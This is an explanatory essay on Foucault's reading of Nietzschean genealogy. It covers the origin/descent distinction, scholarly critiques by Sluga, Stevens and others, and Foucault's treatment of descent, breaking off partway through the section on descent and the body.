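# Foucault's Reading of Nietzschean Genealogy: Descent, Emergence and the Rejection of Origins

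## What is a genealogy, and what was Foucault's essay about?

In everyday speech a genealogy is a record of a family's ancestors. Philosophers use the word for a history of how a value, concept or practice came to be, written to change how we regard it now. The German philosopher Friedrich Nietzsche (1844–1900) set the model for such histories in *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887; some translators prefer *Morals*). Much of the vocabulary now used for them comes from the French philosopher and historian Michel Foucault (1926–1984), who wrote about Nietzsche in a short, dense essay, *Nietzsche, Genealogy, History* (1971).

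The word has since spread well beyond Nietzsche and Foucault. Lorenzini (2020), in *On possibilising genealogy*, applies it to any story of where our beliefs, concepts, values or practices came from, even a story of how they "might be imagined" to have arisen. This includes the invented stories that some English-speaking philosophers use to explain why creatures like us would need a concept such as knowledge. An abstract on Foucault News (2025) gives a narrower definition, which would probably exclude such stories. On this definition, a genealogy in the sense of Nietzsche and Foucault traces the contingent origins by which an institution, practice or concept became part of "a regime of power and control".

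Something is "contingent" if it might not have happened or might have turned out differently. A family may spell its name Smyth because a clerk once wrote it down wrongly. The mistake had causes, but nothing about the family required it. Teleology is the habit of explaining a development by the end it was supposedly moving towards. When a woman becomes a surgeon, her parents may recall that she bandaged her dolls at five and conclude that she was already on her way to medicine. They remember the bandages because of her career, and forget the months when she wanted to drive trains. Her career doesn't explain why she bandaged the dolls.

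### Nietzsche and the "English" historians of morality

In the preface to *Genealogy of Morals*, Nietzsche recalls that the origin of evil already troubled him at thirteen, and that he solved the problem by making God the father of evil. Some training in history and philology (the study of old languages and texts) led him to ask instead under what conditions people devised the judgments "good" and "evil", and whether those judgments have helped or hindered human life. The second question mattered more to him. He calls his hypotheses about origins only one means among many of settling the value of morality, which he thinks everyone before him had taken as given.

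In the first of the three essays that follow, Nietzsche argues that the word "good" has two ancestries. Aristocratic warriors first applied it to themselves, and by "bad" they meant merely common or low, with little blame. The people beneath them, led by priests, could not strike back. Their stored-up resentment (Nietzsche uses the French word *ressentiment*) produced a second scale, on which the powerful were "evil" and patience and humility were "good". He argues that this "slave revolt in morality" began in ancient Judaism and that Christianity carried it to victory.

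The second essay is about guilt and conscience, and it starts from the similarity between the German words *Schuld* (guilt) and *Schulden* (debts). Nietzsche supposes that a debtor who could not pay had to let the creditor enjoy hurting him instead, so early punishment had nothing to do with free will or remorse. Bad conscience developed separately. Once conquerors had founded states and confined people within them, those people could no longer vent their aggression on outsiders, so they turned it on themselves. Christianity then connected debt with bad conscience through the idea of a debt to God that no human being can repay.

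In the third essay Nietzsche asks why the ascetic ideal, the life of poverty, chastity and humility, has appealed so strongly to philosophers and priests. He answers that human beings need a goal, and would rather will nothingness than not will at all. As the introduction to Standard Ebooks' *The Genealogy of Morals* points out, Nietzsche treats science as a later stage of the same ideal, and he includes his own book in this criticism.

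*The Origin of the Moral Sensations* (1877), a short book by Nietzsche's friend Paul Rée, first prompted him to publish on these questions. Nietzsche says he had perhaps never read anything to which he said no so steadily, "proposition by proposition, conclusion by conclusion". He called Rée's approach "English", meaning a way of thinking rather than a nationality. Historians of this kind argued roughly that people first praised unselfish acts because they profited from them, then forgot the profit but kept the praise, so that unselfishness came to seem good in itself.

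Nietzsche thinks that this story starts with the wrong people, since on his account the powerful, rather than the beneficiaries of kindness, coined the word "good". He also thinks it is bad psychology, because people don't forget a usefulness they encounter every day. His more general objection is to Rée's method. Rée took the altruistic way of judging, the one familiar to educated Europeans in 1877, for moral judgment as such, and then looked for its beginnings. He therefore overlooked a much older morality, which consisted in obedience to custom. Rée made the same mistake with punishment. He thought that its point was to deter, but Nietzsche replies that people added deterrence later, and only under certain conditions. In both cases Rée placed a present use at the beginning and presented the result as history, as the surgeon's parents do with the dolls.

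Nietzsche still grants at the start of the *First Essay*, in the Standard Ebooks edition, that these "English psychologists" are the only philosophers to have attempted a history of morality. He advises Rée to stop gazing "haphazardly in the blue" and turn to gray, by which he means what we can document and confirm, the long and barely legible record of the moral past.

It is less clear that Nietzsche thought of "genealogy" as the name of his own method. Jason Ānanda Josephson Storm, in a 2026 book on the history of the term, argues that he did not, and that genealogy was the target of his polemic. Stuart Elden, who has written a series of books on Foucault, discusses the claim in Progressive Geographies' *Initial Thoughts on Jason Ānanda Josephson Storm’s The Genealogy of Genealogy* (2026) and notes that Jacqueline Stevens had questioned Foucault's reading in a similar way in 2003. The preface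 contains evidence for both views. Nietzsche calls Rée's hypotheses "genealogical", and the English translation uses the same word for Nietzsche's own, but the German term that Foucault quotes at that point is *Herkunfthypothesen*, hypotheses about descent. On the other hand, Nietzsche's advice about gray is meant for "a genealogist of morals", so he seems to have wanted better genealogists. The idea of genealogy as a distinctive Nietzschean method owes more to Foucault.

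### Three kinds of history

Thirteen years earlier, in 1874, Nietzsche had asked what history is good for. In *On the Use and Abuse of History for Life*, the second of his four *Untimely Meditations*, he says his age suffers from a "consumptive historical fever". He argues that people need to forget as well as remember, and that a person or culture that cannot forget will be destroyed by its past. He thinks history is healthy when it serves the living, and he describes three ways it can do so.

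Monumental history is for people who want to do something great and find no models among their contemporaries. They learn from it that greatness was possible once and so may be possible again. But it is inaccurate, because to make the past worth imitating, the monumental historian has to play down its differences from the present and pass over causes, until history is hard to tell from myth. Mediocre people can also misuse it by praising the great figures of the past in order to discourage greatness in the present.

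Antiquarian history is for people who preserve and revere the past. Such a person reads the walls and festivals of his town like a diary of his own youth, and feeling rooted there reconciles him to a modest life. But he loses his sense of proportion, so he respects everything old equally, sees anything new as an insult to it, and ends up collecting trivia.

Critical history serves people oppressed by the past. They put part of it on trial, examine it thoroughly and condemn it to free themselves from it. Nietzsche sees a danger here too. As Foucault later summed it up, the critic may cut himself off from everything that actually produced him and sacrifice life to a concern for truth.

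Saar (2002), in *Genealogy and Subjectivity*, holds that this early work already sets the direction of the later genealogical books. This is right about the critical intention, since Nietzsche uses the past to serve a present need in both periods. But Nietzsche changed his mind about the quantity of history. In 1874 he feared that his contemporaries knew too much of it, whereas in 1887 he complained that the knowledge he needed did not yet exist and that nobody had even wanted it.

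### How Foucault came to write the essay

Foucault read Nietzsche's second *Untimely Meditation* on holiday in Italy in 1953. His own essay came out in 1971 in *Hommage à Jean Hyppolite*, a memorial volume for his former teacher, who had died in 1968. Hyppolite had supervised Foucault's student thesis on Hegel, and Foucault succeeded him at the Collège de France in 1970. Hyppolite was a leading French interpreter of Hegel, the German philosopher who saw history as moving through conflict towards the realisation of freedom. The essay was an odd tribute to him because it argues against histories that have a goal. Chaves, in *Nos arquivos de Foucault* (2023), connects the tribute with a line from Nietzsche's *Zarathustra*, that a pupil who remains only a pupil repays his teacher badly. Donald Bouchard and Sherry Simon's English translation appeared in 1977 in the collection *Language, Counter-Memory,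 Practice*.

Foucault's own work was changing at the time. Up to *The Archaeology of Knowledge* (1969) he had called it archaeology. He described systems of thought, meaning the rules that determined what people in a given period could say and know about subjects such as madness or disease. Such descriptions can compare one system with its successor, but they don't explain what forces replaced one with the other. Truth and Power's *I am simply a Nietzschean* dates the turn from archaeology to genealogy to just after the 1969 book and treats the essay as marking that turn. On Elden's account, Foucault meant the essay as a text about Nietzsche, for a while called the supplement to his own archaeology "dynastics", and settled on "genealogy" only some years later. Elden's dating seems safer because he has followed the change of terms in detail. Much of the essay also closely paraphrases Nietzsche,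 so a sentence in it doesn't necessarily state what Foucault himself believed.

Chaves has studied Foucault's preparatory notes, which survive in the Bibliothèque nationale de France. An envelope titled "Genealogy" holds cards that Chaves sorts into five groups. One group starts from the preface to Nietzsche's *Genealogy*. Three more gather passages under the German words for origin, descent and emergence (*Ursprung*, *Herkunft*, *Entstehung*), and the last collects related words such as "invention". Foucault repeatedly checked the French translation against the German and often corrected it. In the essay he used two of the twenty-two passages he had noted under *Ursprung* and eleven of the roughly two dozen under *Herkunft*. The cards are undated, but Chaves traces them back to 1964 at the latest, because Foucault already separated "beginning" from "origin" in Nietzsche in a talk that year.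 He thinks Foucault began writing the essay in about 1968–69.

These cards suggest that Foucault was a more careful reader than is popularly thought. Commentators often quote his remark that the only valid tribute to Nietzsche's thought is "to use it, to deform it, to make it groan and protest". Chaves replies that Foucault said this in a 1975 interview while objecting to how the French read philosophers in general. Careful notes can still lead to a wrong interpretation, and Chaves deliberately leaves aside whether Foucault's was right.

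The essay was one stage in a long engagement. Harcourt (2021), in *Five Modalities of Michel Foucault’s Use of Nietzsche’s Writings (1959–73)*, distinguishes five uses that Foucault made of Nietzsche:

- In 1959–60, introducing a work by Kant, he used Nietzsche critically, to get past a philosophy that kept circling back to human nature.
- In the 1964 talk he treated Nietzsche, along with Marx and Freud, as a specimen of how the nineteenth century interpreted signs. Harcourt calls this the epistemological use.
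- The 1971 essay is the linguistic use, with Nietzsche's vocabulary of origins as the object of study. It grew out of a rereading in the summer of 1967 and two lecture courses at Vincennes, near Paris, in 1969 and 1970.
- At McGill University in April 1971 he drew on Nietzsche for a history of truth itself. Harcourt's word is "alethurgic", from the Greek for "true".
- In Rio de Janeiro in May 1973 the use became political: Foucault took from Nietzsche a way to analyse how struggles for power form the very person who knows.

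The cards strongly support the label "linguistic", but they fit less well with Harcourt's further claim that invention dominates the essay. Foucault devotes a part each to descent and emergence but only a few lines to invention, and he used just one reference from the group of cards to which "invention" belongs. He treats the theme more fully in the lectures he gave abroad. Declercq (2025), in *L'ombre de Nietzsche*, a review of the 2024 edition of this material, describes the Vincennes course as concerned with historical sense and genealogical knowledge, and the Buffalo and McGill lectures as developing the idea that knowledge is a malicious invention.

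### Seven parts and a demand for documents

Foucault divided the essay into seven numbered parts, though the 1971 printing left the numbers out. In part one he describes what genealogy requires of its practitioner and contrasts it with the search for origins. Part two distinguishes Nietzsche's uses of the word "origin" and gives the reasons for distrusting it. Parts three and four deal with descent and emergence. In part five Foucault contrasts "effective history", his term for history without constants or a goal, with the history that historians usually write. In part six he applies genealogy to the historians themselves and asks where their discipline came from. Part seven returns to the three kinds of history Nietzsche described in 1874 and transforms each of them.

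Foucault's essay opens by describing genealogy as "gray, meticulous, and patiently documentary". The word "gray" comes from Nietzsche's advice to Rée. Foucault says the genealogist works on a mass of confused parchments that people have scratched over and recopied many times. In 1874 Nietzsche had credited the antiquarian with a swift understanding of "erased and reused parchments". The echo may be accidental, but Foucault's genealogist uses the same skill for a far less reverent purpose.

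Genealogy requires patience because, according to Foucault, speech and desire have been through invasions, plundering and disguises. He says Rée assumed instead that words had kept their meaning, that desires still pointed in one direction and that ideas had kept their logic. If Rée were right, a historian could start from what "good" means today and reason backwards. But if conquerors or priests once replaced a word's meaning, reflecting on its present meaning will not recover the old one, and only the record can. The demand for detail therefore guards against teleology, because a historian without documents has only the present as a fixed point, and any story he makes up will tend to end there.

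Foucault also wants the genealogist to look for history where we assume there is none, in love, conscience and the instincts. When the same feeling or practice recurs, the genealogist should distinguish the roles it played on each occasion rather than trace a gradual evolution. Even things that failed to happen belong in the account. "Plato, at Syracuse, did not become Mohammed," Foucault remarks. Plato had gone to Sicily hoping to reshape a state by his teaching, but he failed. A historian who cares about contingency would include this episode even though it does not explain how we got here, because for a time things could have gone the other way.

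By this standard, Foucault's essay is not a genealogy. His notes cite Nietzsche's books, and he offers no court records or parish registers to support his claims about punishment or liberty. Nietzsche admitted to a similar lack of historical evidence in 1887, when he wrote that he was still looking for "scholarly, bold, and industrious comrades" to explore the actual history of morality. Foucault came closer to doing that work in *Discipline and Punish* (1975), his history of the prison.

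## Why does Foucault reject the search for origins?

Suppose a collector is looking for the original version of a folk song. He assumes that all the versions people now sing come from one song, that later singers spoiled it, and that he could learn what the song really means from the first version. Then he goes through the old songbooks and finds that the tune came from a hymn, two of the verses from a ballad about a shipwreck, and the chorus from a drinking song. He has learned a lot about the song, but a purer version never existed.

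Foucault thinks that philosophers often treat morality, reason or liberty as this collector treats his song. He calls what they are looking for the *Ursprung*, German for "origin", and in the second part of his essay he identifies three assumptions behind the search for it. He presents his objections as Nietzsche's own, but Nietzsche may have wanted an origin even if Foucault is right to distrust one.

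### Three assumptions about origins

Foucault rejects the search for origins partly because it assumes that a thing has an essence, which was there from the start. On this view, history is a series of masks that the historian removes to reveal the thing's true identity. Foucault answers that things either have no essence or have one that people put together "in a piecemeal fashion from alien forms". By "alien" he means that the parts came from elsewhere and had nothing to do with the later whole.

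His first example is reason. Foucault takes from Nietzsche's *The Dawn* (1881) the idea that even reason, which seems to have a fixed nature, arose by chance, and jokes that this was an altogether "reasonable" way to begin. Nietzsche had added that we would have to guess at the accident as we guess at a riddle, so this is a conjecture. Foucault's next point is easier to check. He says that scholars' devotion to truth and the precision of their methods grew out of their passions, their hatred of one another and their endless quarrels. For example, a scholar who wants to humiliate a rival could search the rival's work for mistakes, and the rival could learn to check his evidence before he publishes, a habit their students may keep long after people forget the feud.

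The second example is liberty, which Foucault calls an "invention of the ruling classes". The phrase comes from Nietzsche's *The Wanderer and His Shadow* (1880), where it applies more narrowly to the doctrine of free will. Nietzsche supposes that people feel freest where they feel most alive. In political life the strong were free and the weak were dependent, and Nietzsche thinks philosophers wrongly carried this experience over into metaphysics, ascribing to all human beings a freedom modeled on a social privilege. Foucault extends the point to liberty in general and concludes that it is not fundamental to human nature.

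Two examples cannot show that nothing has an essence. Gold, for example, has the same atomic structure no matter how much chemists once disagreed about it. Foucault's answer is more plausible for practices and concepts, which people make and change, but even then a historian has to establish it case by case.

People who search for an origin also tend to assume that things were at their best when they began. Foucault quotes Nietzsche's remark that we believe things to be "most precious and essential at the moment of birth". He compares this belief with religious stories in which the world leaves its creator's hands perfect and then decays, so that the origin always comes before the Fall. He argues instead that historical beginnings are lowly in a way that makes our pride look ridiculous. Nietzsche had written that people once tried to demonstrate human greatness by pointing to a divine birth,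 but that a monkey now stands at the entrance to that path.

Here Foucault claims more than he needs to. Even if few things are best at the start, it doesn't follow that they start badly. A historian who refuses to assume a noble beginning shouldn't assume a base one either, and can find out which it was only from the records. Foucault doesn't settle here whether a base beginning would count against a belief.

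The last assumption is that the truth about a thing lies at its origin. On this view, words once matched things exactly, later talk obscured the match, and knowledge is an attempt to recover it. Foucault replies that truth itself has a history, which he outlines using Nietzsche's *Twilight of the Idols* (1889). At first truth was within reach of the wise. Then pious men moved it to another world, where it served as a consolation and a command, and finally people rejected the idea as useless. He adds, from *The Gay Science* (1882), that truth is probably a kind of error that nobody can refute because a long history has hardened it. If so, the searcher has no fixed standard outside history by which to measure what we have lost. This is the most ambitious of the three answers and the hardest to defend, since Foucault presumably wants readers to accept his own account as true.

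### *Ursprung* and *Herkunft*

Foucault attributes these objections to Nietzsche on the basis of Nietzsche's choice of words. He says that Nietzsche used *Ursprung* (origin) in two ways. In this account, Nietzsche often uses the word neutrally and interchangeably with *Herkunft* (descent), *Entstehung* (emergence) or *Geburt* (birth). At other times he stresses it, either by contrasting it with another word or by using it ironically.

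The best example of a contrast is the opening section of *Human, All Too Human* (1878). Nietzsche says there that metaphysicians give the things they value most a miraculous origin (*Wunderursprung*), whereas historical philosophy asks about *Herkunft* and beginnings. Foucault's example of irony is a passage in *The Dawn* on the basis of morality, which philosophers had sought since Plato and which Nietzsche locates in "detestable, narrowminded conclusions". Foucault finds a similar contrast with *Erfindung* ("invention"). Schopenhauer had traced religion to a metaphysical feeling, but Nietzsche traces it to a conjuring trick. In his 1973 lecture in Rio, which Chaves quotes, Foucault made this a rule, saying that when Nietzsche says "invention", he does so to avoid saying "origin".

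Foucault's main evidence is the preface to the *Genealogy*. Nietzsche first describes his subject as the *Herkunft* of our moral prejudices. He then uses *Ursprung* when he recalls his boyhood question about God and evil, which now amuses him. A little later he calls his own mature proposals *Herkunfthypothesen*. Foucault says this choice of word "cannot be arbitrary", because the proposals go back to *Human, All Too Human*, where Nietzsche had used *Ursprung* for the same topics, as in the section title *Ursprung der Gerechtigkeit* ("Origin of Justice"). Foucault infers that by 1887 Nietzsche wanted to oppose the two words, which he had not done ten years earlier.

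Foucault then admits that the opposition doesn't last. By the final paragraphs of the preface, Nietzsche is again using the words neutrally, and in a footnote Foucault lists six sections of the main text that he reads as using them interchangeably.

The evidence is even weaker than this admission suggests. Foucault thinks it significant that Nietzsche describes Rée's work as a search for an *Ursprung*. But Nietzsche had an ordinary reason to use the word, since it appears in Rée's German title, as Foucault notes. Nietzsche also refers to his own hypotheses about the *Ursprung* of morality, in the same section of the preface that contains *Herkunfthypothesen*. Foucault seems to have noticed this, because he filed the section under both words on the cards that Chaves studied.

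The passages that Foucault quotes against lofty origins raise a similar difficulty. He filed the remark about the moment of birth under *Entstehung*, and in the line about the monkey Nietzsche's word is *Abkunft*, "ancestry". Nietzsche is not criticizing something he calls *Ursprung* in either line. A section of *The Gay Science* on logic mixes the vocabulary even more. Its title contains *Herkunft*, its first sentence uses the verb from which *Entstehung* comes, and its second uses an adverb formed from *Ursprung*. So Nietzsche attacked the idea of a pure and noble beginning under several names, and the word he uses in a given sentence is a poor guide to whether he is attacking it.

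Chaves offers a partial defence. In the section on the origin of justice, Nietzsche goes back to the negotiations between the Athenians and the Melians in Thucydides' history of the Peloponnesian War. He argues that justice began as a kind of exchange, and that people later forgot its selfish purpose. He calls this beginning an *Ursprung*, although nothing in it is metaphysical. Chaves concludes that *Herkunft* makes clear what the older word obscured, and that Foucault is teaching us to read the earlier books with more care. This is a good reason for Foucault to prefer *Herkunft* in his own writing, but it doesn't show that Nietzsche had the same preference. Rockhill (2020), in *Foucault, Genealogy, Counter-History*, describes the pair as two opposed conceptions of origin, each with a value judgment built in. That seems right, since Foucault uses *Herkunft* for the approved way to look for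 a beginning and *Ursprung* for the disreputable way, although a dictionary would treat the words as near synonyms.

### Did Nietzsche want an origin after all?

The philosopher Hans Sluga thinks that Foucault treated *Ursprung* (origin) and *Herkunft* (descent) as interchangeable where Nietzsche distinguished them. His essay for Truth and Power discusses two sentences from the second part of the *Genealogy*. In section 2, Nietzsche speaks of "the long history" of the *Herkunft* of responsibility. Sluga says that *Ursprung* would not fit there, since an origin can't literally have a long history. In section 8, Nietzsche writes that the feeling of guilt has its *Ursprung* in the oldest personal relationship, between buyer and seller or creditor and debtor. "Descent" would distort that sentence, yet Foucault lists section 8 among the places where the two words are supposedly interchangeable.

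Sluga concedes that such observations are not conclusive by themselves. Foucault had admitted that the distinction between the words often disappears, and Sluga replies that it is more stable than that. But in section 8 Nietzsche uses *Ursprung* without irony, for his own account of guilt. If the words do differ in meaning, Nietzsche was at least sometimes looking for what Foucault says a true genealogist avoids.

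Sluga believes that this was Nietzsche's larger aim. He takes literally Nietzsche's wish for a complete record of humanity's moral past, and he reads the three essays of the *Genealogy*, which jump from one period to another, as samples of that unwritten history. Foucault never attempted anything on that scale. His history of sexuality, for instance, begins with Europe between the seventeenth and nineteenth centuries.

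According to Sluga, Nietzsche wanted so much history because he accepted that discovering a morality grew out of an error would not affect its value. Someone who learned that Christian values began in resentment could still answer that the values were true. To block that answer, Nietzsche would also need a history of our concept of truth, and eventually of the entire system of valuation, until nothing was left to support the values he wanted to replace. Foucault did not plan to overthrow and replace the whole system, so he could work on one period at a time.

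Sluga makes a strong case that Nietzsche wanted a comprehensive history, but a history that goes back to the beginning need not find anything pure there. Esperanto has an exact beginning, the booklet that L. L. Zamenhof published in 1887, yet Zamenhof built the language from the roots of several older ones. Nietzsche similarly traces guilt back to debt, and the relation between a creditor and a defaulter is not a hidden, perfect form of conscience. Sluga's examples therefore count against the claim that Nietzsche gave up looking for beginnings, but they don't settle whether he believed in the kind of origin that Foucault describes.

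The literary scholar John Pizer, who had also written the essay *The Use and Abuse of Ursprung*, offers a more sweeping defence of origins. In *Toward a Theory of Radical Origin*, Pizer (1995) answers the poststructuralists, the mainly French thinkers who distrusted fixed foundations and tended to regard any philosophy of origin as repressive. Critics usually count Foucault among them. Pizer argues that Nietzsche, like Walter Benjamin, Franz Rosenzweig, Martin Heidegger and Theodor Adorno, developed a philosophy of origin that can withstand the poststructuralists' attack. If he is right about Nietzsche, Foucault's case against origins relies on a philosopher who strongly supports the opposing side. It would also be possible to take origins seriously without making the three assumptions, as the example of debt suggests.

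### Was Nietzsche a genealogist?

In *On the Morals of Genealogy*, Jacqueline Stevens (2003) objects to the name of the method, arguing that Nietzsche used "genealogist" as an insult. In the 1870s the word referred to people who drew up family trees and to biologists who traced the descent of species. Nietzsche took it up in 1873, when he mocked the theologian David Strauss for dressing in "the hairy cloak of our ape-genealogists". Strauss had tried to derive morality from Darwin's theory, and in 1877 Rée tried something similar. Rée never called his own work genealogy, so Stevens infers that Nietzsche gave him the label to make fun of him. In the *Genealogy*, Nietzsche calls the genealogists of morals worthless and naive and recommends "history" to them as the cure.

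Stevens blames the change of meaning on the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze. He begins *Nietzsche and Philosophy* (1962) by stating that Nietzsche "creates the new concept of genealogy", and Stevens points out that he cites no passage where Nietzsche discusses it. Foucault followed Deleuze, a great many academics followed Foucault, and Stevens thinks that together they reversed the word's meaning. Foucault writes that genealogy doesn't restore an unbroken continuity, resemble the evolution of a species or map the destiny of a people. Stevens replies that ordinary genealogies do all of these things. People trace their ancestors because they believe the past has made them who they are.

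Other scholars have since added to her case. Ryan McDermott, in Genealogies of Modernity's *Nietzsche Was Not a Genealogist* (2020), went through Nietzsche's uses of the word and found that "my Genealogy" always refers to the book. He argues that even the title is facetious. He found one note in which Nietzsche considers his own "philosophical genealogy", but there the word just means intellectual ancestry. Storm's *The Genealogy of Genealogy* (2026) proposes to trace the term back past Nietzsche, to its "primordial roots, lowly beginnings, and dangerous inheritance". Two of these three phrases closely echo Foucault's own essay.

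*Nietzsche's Genealogy in Its Relation to History and Philosophy* (2022) counts at least 36 uses of the word "genealogy" in Nietzsche, many of them only references to the title of *On the Genealogy of Morality*, and grants that he says very little about it. But he also wrote about related things under other names, such as the birth, origin and descent of concepts, and the article finds in these writings a continuous practice that goes back to his work as a philologist.

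Nietzsche's insults can also be read more mildly. He complains about the genealogists of morals "until now". Stevens doesn't think this phrase promises better ones, but Salanskis (2023), in *Sobre um Foucault autenticamente nietzschiano, ou como usar genealogicamente as palavras*, takes it to mean that Nietzsche saw himself as joining an existing field and doing the work properly. On this reading, Deleuze was wrong to credit Nietzsche with inventing genealogy, and Stevens is wrong to think he rejected it. Salanskis seems closer to the text, since people who criticize everyone who has done a job so far usually still want it done. Nietzsche's advice about gray also supports this reading.

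Stevens concedes that much of what Nietzsche called history is what Foucault and his followers call genealogy, so her complaint is partly about a label. A defender of Foucault might answer that words often take on new meanings, as "good" did in Nietzsche's own story. Stevens replies that Foucault presented his new meaning of "genealogy" as Nietzsche's old one instead of changing it openly, and that his readers then repeated it on his authority.

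### Using Nietzsche or reporting him

The usual defence is that Foucault never meant to report Nietzsche's views, so his departures from them are not mistakes. *Nietzsche, Foucault, And Genealogy* says that he "uses Nietzsche, rather than interpret him". The essay acknowledges that Foucault reads selectively, takes ideas out of their historical setting and often misses Nietzsche's rhetorical tricks, but it questions whether fidelity is the best way to judge one complex thinker's response to another.

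Foucault described his own use of Nietzsche in similar terms. In a 1983 interview, which Salanskis quotes, he said that the history of Nietzsche's thought interested him less than the challenge he had felt on first reading him. A year later he listed Nietzsche among the authors one thinks and works with but does not write about. According to Sluga, Foucault said in his last interview that he had tried to see what he could do in various fields with Nietzsche's texts, and also with "anti-Nietzschean theses", which he still called Nietzschean.

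This defence works well for *Discipline and Punish*, where Nietzsche is mostly in the background, but badly for the 1971 essay. There Foucault writes about Nietzsche, cites him by section number and builds an argument on where particular German nouns appear. Because this argument relies on the wording of a preface, that wording could also prove Foucault wrong.

Foucault also qualifies his claim about Nietzsche. He asks why Nietzsche challenges the pursuit of the origin, "at least on those occasions when he is truly a genealogist". If Nietzsche does look for an origin, as in the section on guilt, Foucault can say that he wasn't truly being a genealogist. This makes the claim almost impossible to refute but much less informative, because Foucault has decided in advance which passages count.

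If the philology fails, Foucault could no longer claim that Nietzsche set *Herkunft* against *Ursprung* as a matter of method, or that Nietzsche had stopped looking for first beginnings. His case against the three assumptions would be no weaker, because it never depended on the German words. The hymn book shows that the collector is wrong about his folk song, whatever Nietzsche meant by *Ursprung*. Foucault would lose only the support of a famous name, although in 1971 that support probably did a lot to persuade his readers.

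Part of Foucault's reading is also accurate as an account of Nietzsche. Salanskis argues that Foucault correctly identified the method of the first essay of the *Genealogy*, which traces changes in the meanings of moral words. Nietzsche observes there that the German *schlecht*, now "bad", once described a plain or simple man without reproach, and that the Greek *agathos*, "good", at first meant "well-born". A historian who assumed that "good" had an essential meaning would never have looked for these changes. Nietzsche himself therefore made the objection to essences, using evidence from the history of words.

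Salanskis is more doubtful about contingency. Foucault later said that genealogy should reveal the contingency that made us what we are, so that we might become something else. But when Nietzsche says that reason arose by chance, he may mean only that nobody intended it. Darwin used the word in this way for variations whose causes he didn't know. An event can be an accident in this sense and still be unavoidable, like a rockfall. Nietzsche also taught the love of fate and the eternal return of all things, which are hard to reconcile with the idea that history might have gone differently, so Foucault would need his own argument for that idea.

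## What does the study of descent look for?

Foucault begins the third part of his essay with the ordinary sense of the German word *Herkunft*: stock or descent, membership of an old group bound by blood, tradition or class. He then uses the word for almost the opposite purpose, to show that what seemed to be one thing came from many unrelated things.

Foucault's French word for *Herkunft* is *provenance*. Clare O'Farrell, in a comment on Foucault News, finds the usual English translation, "descent", unhelpful and prefers "where things come from". Her phrase is clearer, but it loses the suggestion of bloodlines, which Foucault needs because he invokes the idea of a bloodline in order to undermine it.

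### Many beginnings and many mistakes

Foucault claims that wherever people see a single identity, the genealogist will find "numberless beginnings". The genealogist looks for marks smaller than the individual, which happen to cross in one person. For example, a woman may think of thrift as simply part of her character, but it may have come from a grandmother who had lived through rationing and made her finish every plate, a Sunday-school teacher who told her that waste was a sin, and a year she spent at twenty-two paying off a boyfriend's debts. Foucault's own example is the Germans, who thought they had explained their complexity by saying that they had a double soul. Following Nietzsche, he thinks they had far more than two souls to account for.

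Foucault also claims that the study of descent reveals accidents where people see a plan. In his view, the things we value came from small deviations, complete reversals, false appraisals and "faulty calculations". A footnote refers to a passage in the third essay of Nietzsche's *Genealogy* about the dull misery that sometimes spreads through whole populations. Nietzsche suggests that this misery may come from a bad diet, malaria or a move to the wrong climate, and that part of the sense of sin began when people who didn't know the bodily cause looked for a moral one.

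Some things do come from plans, though. In the 1790s French scientists set out to make the metre one ten-millionth of the distance from the North Pole to the equator. They misjudged the shape of the earth, so the metre came out about a fifth of a millimetre short, and it still is. The plan explains why there is a metre at all, but a historian who looked only for the plan would miss the error.

Nietzsche often links *Herkunft* with *Erbschaft*, "inheritance". Foucault says that what we inherit is "an unstable assemblage of faults, fissures, and heterogeneous layers". It is like a house that each owner extended on foundations of a different depth, so that cracks keep opening where the extensions meet.

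This doesn't follow from the first two claims. Bronze is made from copper and tin, which have separate histories, but it is harder than either. Mixed sources can produce a stable result, so evidence of instability must come from how the thing behaves now. If the thrifty woman can't throw away stale bread but lends money to anyone in debt, her grandmother's lesson and her own bad year still lead her to act in conflicting ways. If she handles bread and money by the same rule, the two influences have probably fused.

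### The scholar's father

Foucault illustrates descent with a scholar who collects facts and accounts for them carefully. The scholar believes that his attention is disinterested and his devotion to objectivity is pure. Foucault says that a study of the scholar's descent (*Herkunft*) would soon uncover the scribe's official papers and the lawyer's pleadings.

The example comes from sections 348 and 349 of *The Gay Science*, where Nietzsche says that a trained eye can detect the family trade behind a scholar's book. The sons of clerks and registrars, whose fathers sorted papers into drawers, think a problem is nearly solved once they have arranged it. A lawyer's son wants first to win his case and then, perhaps, to be right. The sons of Protestant clergymen and schoolmasters think they have proved a claim when they have only stated it with warmth, because people always believed their fathers.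 Nietzsche adds that Jewish scholars rely on logic because they are used to people not believing them, and logic compels even the prejudiced to agree. Foucault leaves out the clergymen and the Jews, and he merges the clerk's son and the lawyer's son, whom Nietzsche treats as different types, into the ancestry of a single ideal.

Neither of them offers evidence. Nietzsche's next example is that Darwinists made too much of the struggle for existence because most students of nature came from poor families who knew how hard it was to make a living. Darwin doesn't fit this explanation, since his father was a rich doctor. Some readers may think Nietzsche's own background confirms his theory, because he was the son of a Lutheran pastor.

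Nietzsche's claim about scholars could mean, among other things, that individual scholars pick up habits of mind at home. University registers often recorded the father's occupation, so a historian could take a few hundred scholars and ask readers who did not know their backgrounds to judge how much each book relied on classification. If clerks' sons classified more than other students of the same teacher, that would support Nietzsche's claim. If they classified more overall, but not more than other students of the same teacher, they probably learned the habit at the university.

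It could also mean that scholarship as a practice took its methods from offices and courts. To show this, a historian would need evidence that clerks or lawyers were the first to use a technique, such as numbering documents or cross-examining a witness's account, and that it reached scholars through particular people or manuals. The claim would be weaker if scholars had the technique earlier, or if equally careful scholarship grew up where there were no such offices.

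The cases of Lorenzo Valla and Jean Mabillon show why the difference matters. In 1440 Valla exposed the Donation of Constantine, a document supposedly granting the pope power over the western Roman Empire, as a forgery. He was a lawyer's son, and he wrote his proof as a speech while working for a king who was quarrelling with the pope, so he fits both versions. In 1681 Mabillon, a monk from a peasant family, published the classic rules for telling genuine charters from forged ones. Monasteries used charters to defend their lands and privileges, and Mabillon wrote after a Jesuit scholar had cast doubt on some of the oldest. His case counts against the inheritance of habits from a father and supports descent from legal disputes. The second version seems more promising, and it is closer to what Foucault needs, since he wants to explain an ideal that scholars share whatever their fathers did.

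### Descent and the body

Finally, Foucault claims that descent "attaches itself to the body". It shows in the nerves, temperament, digestion and breathing, and its field includes everything that touches the body, such as diet, climate and soil. He takes an example from *The Dawn*, where Nietzsche traces the value people place on the contemplative life partly to bodily states such as exhaustion. Nietzsche supposes that in barbarous times, a man who was tired, ill or sated became less dangerous to his neighbours, expressed his gloom in words instead of deeds, and so became a thinker or a prophet.

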